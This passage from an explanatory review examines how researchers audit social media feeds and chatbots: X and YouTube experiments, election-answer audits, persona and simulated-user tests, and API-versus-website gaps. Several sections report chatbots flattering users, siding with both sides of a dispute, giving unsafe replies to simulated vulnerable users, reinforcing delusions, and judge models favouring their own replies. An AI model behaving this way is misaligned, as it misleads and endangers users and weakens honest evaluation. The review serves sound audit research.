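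The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports warmth towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each change is comparable to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Short surveys inside the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these had faded by the final survey. Participants are unlikely to have just given the answers the researchers wanted, since 74.2% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

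These two effects are nearly equal and opposite, even though the changes in exposure differed greatly in size. One group saw 91.2% fewer hostile posts than its controls, and the other saw only 23.1% more. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than removing one. However, this experiment isn't enough to determine how the effect depends on the number of hostile posts people see, because the added posts all came from the participant's own side, the removed ones came from both, and the intervals for both effects nearly reach zero.

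Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm in 2023 had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. This is more surprising because the experiment that added hostile posts showed that a feed can change affective polarisation within a week, and the AI-agent audit of X had found polarising posts more common in the algorithmic feed. Together, these findings would suggest that switching the algorithm on makes people colder towards the other party.

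The studies covered different years and defined polarising posts differently, which may account for the mismatch. Or something else in the algorithmic feed, such as its extra entertainment, may have offset the hostility.

### A nudge tested on puppets and then on people

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tried the same kind of intervention on sock puppets and on people, which allows a rare direct comparison. They played news videos in a background browser tab so that YouTube would treat the videos as part of the user's history and recommend more news from reliable, politically balanced sources.

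The researchers developed the intervention, which plays news videos in the background, on 8,600 puppets that replayed the histories of 215 real users. Playing one news video every ten minutes raised news recommendations by a factor of up to 1.49, and recommendations of political videos from non-news channels by up to 1.63. The researchers then built this setting into a browser extension and recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month. The extension only recorded activity in the first and fourth weeks. In the second and third, it also played the background videos for a randomly chosen group. The analysis covers 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study.

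The change in news recommendations went in the direction the puppet results had suggested. In the group with background videos, news rose from 7.90% of recommendations to 16.42%. But political videos from non-news channels did not noticeably increase, although the puppet results had suggested a larger rise for them than for news. The puppets had short histories of fewer than 100 videos, which may have made their recommendations easier to change.

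People also watched more news, which rose from 4.50% of their viewing in the first week to 18.67% while the extension was playing the background videos. In the fourth week, after the extension had stopped playing them, news fell to 8.71% of viewing but was still 19.02% of recommendations, so an auditor who recorded only recommendations would have missed the decline in viewing.

Another group instead saw a banner about the benefits of news. The banner had no significant effect on what they watched, so changing the recommendations worked better than trying to persuade users.

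Watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarisation or support for democratic norms. This is weak evidence about persuasion by slanted feeds, because the added news was balanced and gave people little reason to move in one political direction. The study was also small. With 430 people in the background-video group and 336 in the control group, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would have had only about a 40% chance of reaching significance, before any gain in precision from adjusting for people's earlier answers.

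### Where audits and experiments agree and where they part

Sock-puppet audits and experiments on real users agree most closely about which posts X shows, despite differences in method and a change of owner after the earliest study. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected from real Americans in 2023, conservative posts were 19.9% more common under the algorithm. A year later, the AI-agent audit found that right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common.

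Twitter's experiment randomised more people than any other discussed here, but it did not measure their beliefs. It supports the same kind of claim as an audit, with much better evidence that the result applies to real users.

The experiments that measured attitudes show that changes in served content do not reliably predict changes in opinion. Large changes in what people saw on Facebook, Instagram and the copy of YouTube had little or no measured effect on attitudes. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), which gave X users a week of each feed, found that their behaviour changed with the feed while their perceptions stayed much the same. On X in 2023, however, a modest change in political slant accompanied a clear change in opinion. An audit could not have ranked these cases by their effect on belief.

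The experiments also do not show that algorithms in general push people to the right. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi interprets the effect as a by-product of ranking for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If the most engaging political posts in another country came from the left, the same kind of ranking might move people to the left.

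Both methods also leave out the people who make the content. Kevin Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, argues that social media's largest effect is on producers, who learn from likes and audience figures what to make next. An experiment on a few thousand users cannot detect this effect, because its treatment and control groups both choose from what those producers have already made. If every user switched to a chronological feed, producers would face different incentives. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that such a switch would reduce engagement on average but increase it in about a third of the months studied. It also estimates that the switch would spread attention more evenly among the opinion leaders users already follow.

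## Chatbot audits with scripted prompts and simulated users

Because a chatbot sends nothing until someone writes to it, an auditor has to decide what the user says, and that choice becomes part of what the audit measures. A TikTok audit can begin without this choice, because a new account receives videos before its owner has done anything.

Many auditors write a fixed list of questions and send it repeatedly, as in a scraping audit. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Other auditors have testers pose as a type of person, such as a teenager or a supporter of a particular party. For longer conversations, they use a user simulator, an AI model prompted to play the human side. It reads each reply before writing the next message, so it can push back or ask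 for more.

The replies then need grading. Analysts can check a few hundred against official sources, but larger audits usually rely on another model, called a judge, which receives the conversation and a set of criteria and returns a label or a score. An audit may therefore involve the chatbot being tested, a model that plays the user and a judge. A mistake by either of the last two can look like a fault in the chatbot.

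### Election answers and what counts as wrong

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots on voting in ten US states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five loaded questions that contained a false or misleading claim. They sent every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. Before grading, they compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. A model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then graded the flagged responses by hand.

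Twenty-nine percent of the English answers to ordinary questions were incomplete or incorrect. GPT-5.5 gave a complete and correct answer 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The chatbots did better on the loaded questions, and none endorsed the false claims in more than 4% of cases.

The 29% includes incomplete answers, which were correct on the main point but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Other auditors used different standards. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US non-profit States United, reports no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, although ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an audit by Forum AI in which 90% of election answers failed.

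| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate | 6% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| States United, early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
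| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The audits covered different questions, chatbots and months, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the first three rows describe the same answers, and the failure rate rises from 6% to 29% only because the definition of failure changes.

Google's 0% is also partly due to a change during the study. Around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which left no written answer that could give a wrong deadline. The change also spoiled a test of personalisation, in which States United compared answers from a private window with those from a Google account given a history of election-sceptic browsing. All 79 of the account's responses came after the change and were lists of links, while some of the private-window responses came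 before it. States United therefore could not separate the effect of the browsing history from that of the update, the same problem as with twin TikTok accounts run on different days.

The strongest claim from de la Fuente and colleagues is that writing in Spanish made the chatbots' answers worse. The chatbots answered 71% of the ordinary questions completely and correctly in English but only 55% in Spanish. The questions, states and models were the same, and with 900 answers in each language, a 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of chatbots with close scores is less certain, because each chatbot answered only 150 ordinary questions per language, once each. The error rate is also not a national estimate, since the researchers chose states partly for their recent rule changes and legal disputes.

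The audit also doesn't show how many voters received a bad answer. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), only 0.74% of 202,521 conversations were about the midterm elections.

### Posing as a voter or a teenager

Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested whether four chatbots could match voters to parties. The authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check*. In 56% of cases, the chatbots recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, the two parties then leading the polls. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025). The chatbots rarely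 recommended some parties, even when a profile matched their positions perfectly.

The profiles provide a standard for accurate advice, whereas in the TikTok audit of the 2024 US election it was unclear what an unbiased feed would have contained. Each party had the same number of profiles, and the test covered at least 11 parties, so accurate advice would have put those two parties first in at most about 18% of cases. The authority can therefore claim that these chatbots often gave wrong advice to people with the views of a smaller or more centrist party.

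The audit can't show that 56% of real voters would receive the same two names, or that any fixed share would receive bad advice. Real voters are not spread evenly across parties, and many would have been a good match for one of those two. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) also reports that chatbots favoured certain parties.

Companies also use personas to test chatbots. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into a project that Meta called routine safety work. Hundreds of contractors opened dummy accounts with ages under 18 and sent prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without telling the companies behind them. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. In one of those prompts, the tester posed as a pregnant 13-year-old and asked where to buy pills.

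One dangerous reply to such an account shows that a chatbot's safeguards for minors can fail. The contractors would also have to send the same prompts from adult accounts to show that the chatbot treats teenagers differently. A failure rate across all 45,000 prompts would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary teenagers get dangerous replies, because the contractors were trying to get answers that the chatbots are meant to refuse.

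### When an explanation counts as persuasion

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how often chatbots use persuasive techniques without being told to persuade. They turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts into a one-sentence question. The posts came from four forums, on politics, mental health, marketing and simple explanations of complicated things. A user simulator continued the conversation in one of 15 response styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. It stopped when it judged that the user had the information they wanted.

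The researchers put every question in every style to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3. They did this once with minimal instructions and once with instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations (40 × 15 × 5 × 2). Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40.

The study found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies (99.96%) and in 63.4% of 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts. Logical appeal was the most common technique in the models' replies, appearing in 68.9% of them but only 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony.

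Poungpeth and colleagues write in their abstract that models "spontaneously persuade the user in virtually all conversations". The labels behind this claim describe only the text, so it is not a finding about the effect on users. Under this scheme, an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal, and asking a smoker why they want to quit now counts as prompting "reflective thinking". One of the 40 starting questions asks why so many more people now develop gluten intolerance. A chatbot could hardly answer that without giving a reason, which would count as a logical appeal.

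The labelling instructions allowed for replies with no technique, but all three worked examples contained at least one. A measure that is positive for 99.96% of replies cannot distinguish persuasive replies from the rest, and it could barely rise even if the models tried much harder to persuade.

The gap between models and people is also hard to interpret, because a longer text has more chances to contain a technique. Suppose that every sentence, whoever writes it, has a 28.5% chance of containing one (the numbers here are invented). A three-sentence comment would then contain at least one technique with probability

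1 − (1 − 0.285)³ = 63.4%

and a 20-sentence reply with probability

1 − (1 − 0.285)²⁰ = 99.9%

The whole gap could then come from length. The labelling was also less reliable for the Reddit comments, with an accuracy score of 73.3% against expert labels, compared with 98.1% for the models' replies. If it mostly erred by missing techniques, the human figure is too low. Only 58.3% of its labels for the models' replies matched one that either expert had chosen, so the frequencies of individual techniques are also uncertain.

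The replies may also differ from those real users would get, because the researchers gave each model the transcript and asked it to "generate the next response AI would make" instead of just passing on the user's message. A model might write much the same thing to a real user, but the researchers tested this prompt only against another way of simulating the conversation, not against direct replies.

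Comparisons among the models' replies are more trustworthy, because they were all labelled the same way. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall. The topic and the choice of model mattered more than the user's response style. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing (presenting something in a particular light) became 18.4 percentage points more common, and prompts for reflection fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%.

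The audit therefore supports a claim about the models' style. In these simulated conversations, the models mostly gave reasons and evidence, offered more encouragement when the topic was mental health, and wrote differently when told to persuade. This last result is useful because many experiments on AI persuasion give the model that instruction. But Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure anyone's beliefs, and they acknowledge that a message can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. To measure influence, researchers would have to give real people the same information with and without the technique and compare what they believed afterwards.

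### Simulated users who apply pressure

The simulated users in that audit left once they had what they wanted. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulated users that tried to make the chatbot fail. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 resulting characters and was told to stay in role while trying to draw out an unsafe reply.

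Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulator decided that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including an overall score for "concerning behavior".

Concerning behaviour was most severe with the characters who had psychosis or mania, and increased as conversations went on. Characters without a mental-health vulnerability received significantly safer replies to the same kinds of request. Because the researchers assigned the characters, the differences between these groups show the characters' causal effect on what the chatbots wrote.

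To check the scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States, who gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges. The doctors' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge model for single exchanges. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The model therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but the doctors did not agree very closely.

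If the doctors' disagreements were random, averaging the ratings of a large panel would remove them. The judge's expected correlation with that average would be

0.49 / √0.41 = 0.77

That would make it a fairly good substitute for a panel. But if the doctors disagreed because they held different views of good care, there would be no single standard for the model to match. The doctors also saw only one exchange at a time, although the study's main concern is harm that builds up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who helped write the characters, rated 270 whole conversations, and his scores agreed more closely with the judge's (an intraclass correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

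The doctors gave the simulated users' messages an average realism rating of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. They were judging whether a real person might write such a message, so their ratings don't measure how often people do.

The scores depended partly on which models simulated the users and judged the chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest average, 1.02, and GPT-5 was next with 3.02. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both simulator and judge, and its score rose to 1.90. It would probably still rank first, since another chatbot's score would have to drop from 3.02 or higher to below 1.90 with the same change that raised Claude's. But its score nearly doubled, so the scores are a poor guide to the absolute level of risk.

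Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one bad reply leads to others. They took conversations in which the chatbot had written a clearly concerning reply, replaced that reply with a safer one, and let the conversations continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored an average of 0.41 points lower on a ten-point scale than in matched copies that kept the original reply. This is good causal evidence about how these conversations develop, though the effect is small.

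The researchers describe their results as a "risk floor". The audit shows that the chatbots can respond in these ways to a vulnerable character. It does not set a minimum for how often they do so in ordinary use, because real people with depression or psychosis are not usually trying to make a chatbot fail. It also cannot show that a chatbot worsens anyone's illness, since the simulated users had no illness.

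*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a much wider range of behaviour. Its 809 criteria cover things a chatbot should do, such as encouraging a student's own reasoning, and things it should avoid, such as using pet names. Each criterion had three scenarios, each with an adult and a teenage version. The benchmark tested ten models on every version, in 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

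The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed most in how often they avoided the undesirable behaviour, with DeepSeek V4 Flash at 29.8% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 68.4%. In one scenario, a simulated user was deciding whether to move for a new job. Terra first offered a way to weigh the options, but when the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer". The researchers count this as taking over the user's decision, though some people would see it as answering the user's question.

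Ten experts on the project rated the realism of 86 simulated conversations at 3.07 out of 4 on average. They judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9% of the conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates they report do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

A separate panel of 19 outside experts tested the judge, whose verdict matched the majority's in 83.3% of cases. However, only four of the 809 criteria had conversations rated by several experts. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the criterion in 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten, and rejected them in three.

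Some criteria may be too easy to fail. On seven criteria about intruding on users' planning, the models failed in every conversation, 420 in all. As with the 7,654 replies out of 7,657, a result this uniform may reflect the criteria more than the models. The researchers say they need to check the criteria and judgments before attributing the result entirely to the models.

The large differences between models are firmer evidence because every model faced the same scenarios, and the simulated user pursued the same objectives at set points in the conversation. ImpactBench therefore supports the claim that, under this kind of pressure, DeepSeek V4 Flash showed undesirable behaviour far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra. Small differences near the top are less reliable, partly because the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested and ranked second. In the mental-health study, models rated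 their own replies 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than other models rated them.

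## Whether chatbot audits capture what real users receive

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, who asked for it and probably reads at least part of it. A chatbot audit therefore records something closer to what could affect a user's beliefs than an audit of YouTube's suggestions does, provided that the recorded replies are like those real users receive.

Auditors have more difficulty reproducing what a real user receives from a chatbot than from a video feed, because a chatbot's reply depends on the user's exact words, the conversation so far, and anything the chatbot has stored from earlier conversations. Auditors can copy a YouTube viewer's history by playing the same videos on another account. Resending a user's messages to a chatbot works less well, because the chatbot may answer the first message differently, and the user's second message may then make no sense.

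Small differences in wording can affect the quality of a chatbot's answers. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, using prompts in several English dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in dialects whose speakers often face discrimination, and typos made the problem worse. An auditor who writes prompts only in careful standard English would miss this difference.

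### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

An audit can mismeasure every chatbot it tests and still rank them correctly. Suppose, in an invented example, that chatbot A flatters real users in 30% of its replies and chatbot B in 20%. One auditor uses a simulated user that fishes for compliments, which raises both rates by 15 percentage points and leaves the ranking unchanged. Another sends realistic messages through the API, which leaves out the instruction on B's website telling the model not to flatter people. That omission could raise B's measured rate enough to reverse the ranking.

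| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What real users receive | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Audit with a simulated user that fishes for compliments | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
| Audit through the API | 30% | 38% | −8 points |

The first audit correctly shows which chatbot flatters users more, even though its rates for both are wrong. The second audit's rate for A is exactly right, but it ranks the two chatbots in the wrong order.

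In symbols, let Yₛ be the true rate for system s and Mₛ the measured one. Let b be an error that affects every system equally, and cₛ an error that depends on the system:

Mₛ = Yₛ + b + cₛ

M_A − M_B = (Y_A − Y_B) + (c_A − c_B)

The shared error b cancels out of the comparison, as it does when auditors compare groups of puppets on X. The errors c_A and c_B cancel only if they are equal. An error can also be proportional. If an audit doubled every rate, A would still look worse than B, but by 20 points instead of 10. Running more conversations does not remove any of these errors.

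To find out whether an audit's error is the same for every system, researchers need to test at least two systems both in the audit's conditions and in more realistic ones. If the two sets of results differ by the same amount for each system, comparisons between systems are safe.

### APIs and websites

Many auditors use an API because it is cheaper and easier to automate than the website the public uses. But the website may add hidden instructions, safety filters and other layers between the user and the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between the two for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families.

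Between March and May 2026, researchers sent identical prompts to each website and to the closest matching model in the API. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six covered subjects such as science, maths and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them). The researchers sent each question five times by each route, with the website and API copies going out within seconds of each other. They switched off memory, chat history and, where they could, web search.

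The systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6), and all seven scored higher through the API. The API answers were also more consistent. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the websites.

The 3.4-point loss on the websites was an average, and the gap for a single system on a single benchmark ranged from 3 points in the website's favour to 28 points in the API's. Because the gap varied, the API did not always rank the seven systems in the same order as the websites. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, averaged 0.52. It was 0.07 for the maths questions, on which every system scored above 93%, and 0.96 for expert knowledge, on which API scores ran from 14% to 63%. An API audit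 is therefore much better at distinguishing chatbots with very different scores than at ranking those with similar scores.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the websites. For five systems, they added publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions. This made the API's answers nearly as consistent as the websites' but hardly changed the average accuracy gap between the two. Changing how randomly the model chose its words had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing how much it reasoned had a significant effect in only one of eight tests.

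The study does not show what causes the gap. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that a website and its API ran exactly the same model. Auditors therefore have no known setting that would make an API reproduce the website's results.

### More sycophancy on the websites

The sycophancy benchmark had the largest average gap. It is also the most relevant to influence, because a chatbot that always sides with users could make them surer of views they already hold.

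The test used 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. One post in each pair was written from the perspective of someone Reddit users had judged to be in the right. The other told the dispute from the opposing side, so its writer was in the wrong. A chatbot counted as sycophantic on a pair if it sided with both writers.

On average, the systems did this for 20.9% of pairs through the API and 32.8% on the websites, a gap of 11.9 points (95% interval 9.6 to 14.2).

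| System | Sided with both writers, API | Sided with both writers, website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |

This error depends on the system. GPT 5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven through the API but the third least sycophantic on the websites, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most sycophantic. An auditor who used only the API would have identified the wrong chatbot as the most sycophantic one for website users.

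The circulated instructions did not make the models' rates consistently match their websites' either. They raised GPT 5.4 Thinking's rate to 26.6%, close to its website's, but raised Gemini 3 Flash Fast's to 44.1%, well above its website's, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's to 12.0%, further from its website's.

### The same questions in real users' accounts

With memory switched off, the websites in that study had little information about who was asking. An earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), used the accounts of 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, recruited through a paid survey site. The users were split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants pasted 13 questions into their own accounts, each in a new chat, and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the questions each asked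 for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. The other four came from benchmarks on medicine and ethics.

The researchers put the same questions to the same models through the API, with no history. They also tried three kinds of sock puppet. The first began with a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, followed by the question. The second used a conversation chosen for its relevance to the question, and the third used a short invented profile of the user.

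For the recommendations, they took 100 answers from each group and measured variety in three ways:

- the number of different items recommended, from 5 if every answer was the same to 500 if no item appeared twice
- how often the five most popular items appeared
- entropy, which is highest when recommendations are spread evenly over many items

On all nine questions and all three measures, real accounts received more varied recommendations than the API gave. When asked about companies, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. An auditor who relied on the API would have greatly overstated how often users see either name.

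The puppets with an invented profile came closest to the variety of recommendations real users received, and sometimes exceeded it, while those with a real conversation history received less variety. But a thousand invented users could be recommended as wide a range of companies as a thousand real users, with little overlap between the two lists.

The medical questions also drew a wider range of answers in real accounts. On one question, users received all four possible answers. These results are weak evidence about accuracy in general, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the API's answers already varied.

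The comparison also combines two differences. For a fixed question, let R(route, history) be the share of replies with some feature, such as a recommendation of Tesla. Then

R(website, own history) − R(API, none) = [R(website, none) − R(API, none)] + [R(website, own history) − R(website, none)]

The study measured only the sum of two effects, that of the website and that of personalisation. Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found that websites were less consistent than APIs even with memory off, so some of the extra variety may not have come from differences between users. The identical-twin check from TikTok audits would help separate this variation from personalisation. If each person had asked every question twice, the researchers could have compared the differences between two answers in one account with the differences between accounts.

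The sample was also unusual in some ways. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, and some of those who left did not want to create or log in to a chatbot account. ChatGPT users had to turn memory on for the study, so the answers they received may have been more personalised than usual. Of the 32 working links to participants' chats that the researchers checked, four contained earlier conversation, against the instructions, and one had substantively wrong content.

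### What a history does to sycophancy

A user's history can also change whether a chatbot agrees with them, which may matter more than how varied its film suggestions are. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students spend two weeks asking a chatbot provided for the study whatever they would normally ask an AI model. The students averaged 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without each student's history, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

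All the replies came through APIs, so this comparison isolates the effect of the history. The largest effects came from a memory profile, a short summary of the user like those that commercial chatbots keep. It raised the measured sycophancy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45%, Claude Sonnet 4 by 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini by 16%, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. An audit without memory would therefore understate sycophancy by different amounts for different models, making comparisons between them unreliable.

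Some of the effect did not depend on the model knowing the user. An invented conversation unrelated to the student raised Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy by 15%, while the memory profile made no significant difference. Auditors who want to measure personalisation need an unrelated conversation as a control, because a model may become more agreeable after any long conversation.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics and had the students rate how well the explanations reflected their own views. Giving a model a student's history moved its explanations closer to the student's views only if the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least fairly accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. When a model inferred the views correctly, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale. A sock puppet with no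 history gives the model nothing to infer views from, so it cannot reveal this effect.

### Simulated users and real ones

User simulators introduce their own errors. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a framework for measuring these errors. They collected about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. Each conversation had at least four user messages about a single task. A model summarised each user's goal, and a simulator then pursued that goal with a chatbot.

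The framework compares the two sets of conversations on eight features: the user's aims, feedback to the chatbot, emotions, personal details, knowledge, message length, style and writing errors. It compares whole sets because a single simulated conversation can look natural even if the set is unlike real use. For example, real users sometimes thank a chatbot, but a set in which nearly everyone does would be unrealistic.

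For features with categories, such as types of feedback, the measure of difference is

½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of category k among real users and qₖ is its share among simulated ones. The table gives this difference as a percentage, so lower scores are more realistic. Six of the seven simulators were general models told to act either as "a human user" (generic) or as a character invented to suit the task (detailed). The seventh, UserLM, was a model trained on real users' messages.

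| Users | Words written per conversation | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | | |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, detailed | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, detailed | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

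The general models wrote two to fourteen times as much as real people. They also gave more praise, revealed more about their supposed lives and mostly made fewer writing errors. Giving them a detailed character made them less realistic about personal details, probably because they kept mentioning facts a real person would leave out. This matters for an audit of influence because a chatbot needs personal details to tailor its replies.

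UserLM came closest to real users on most measures. It had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations in the test. The real users had also talked to other chatbots, while every simulator talked to GPT-4o mini, so some of the differences between simulators and real users may be reactions to different replies.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, avoided that last problem by giving people and simulators the same chatbot. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators tended to give all their information at the start and quietly change course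 when the chatbot made a mistake, where people were more likely to object. The chatbot completed more tasks with simulated customers than with human ones. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. (The humans were also acting, since researchers had paid them to play a customer. Someone who had really lost a flight might have been angrier still.)

The error also varies with the task and the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made a shopping chatbot look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. Changing the model that simulated the user changed the chatbot's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

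These tests used practical tasks, so they do not show how well a simulator imitates someone arguing about politics or confiding a fear. But overly cooperative simulated users would probably distort an audit of influence too. If a simulated user accepts everything the chatbot writes, the audit cannot show whether the chatbot would change its answers under pressure. The mental-health audit with simulated patients had the opposite problem, because its users pressed for unsafe replies more persistently than most people would.

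### Delusions in the API and on the website

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of route affects longer conversations about false beliefs. The study compared ChatGPT-4o with its successor, ChatGPT-5, in 14 scenarios that included conspiracy theories and the early signs of mania. The AI model Kimi K2 played a trusting user, with instructions to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking but not to steer the conversation there itself.

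Each scenario ran for 20 exchanges with each chatbot through each route, which gave 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (reinforcing delusions, escalating the drama, flattery and harmful advice) and four protective ones (pushing back, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total per reply.

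| Behaviour and route | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour, API | 12.70 | 1.95 | 10.75 |
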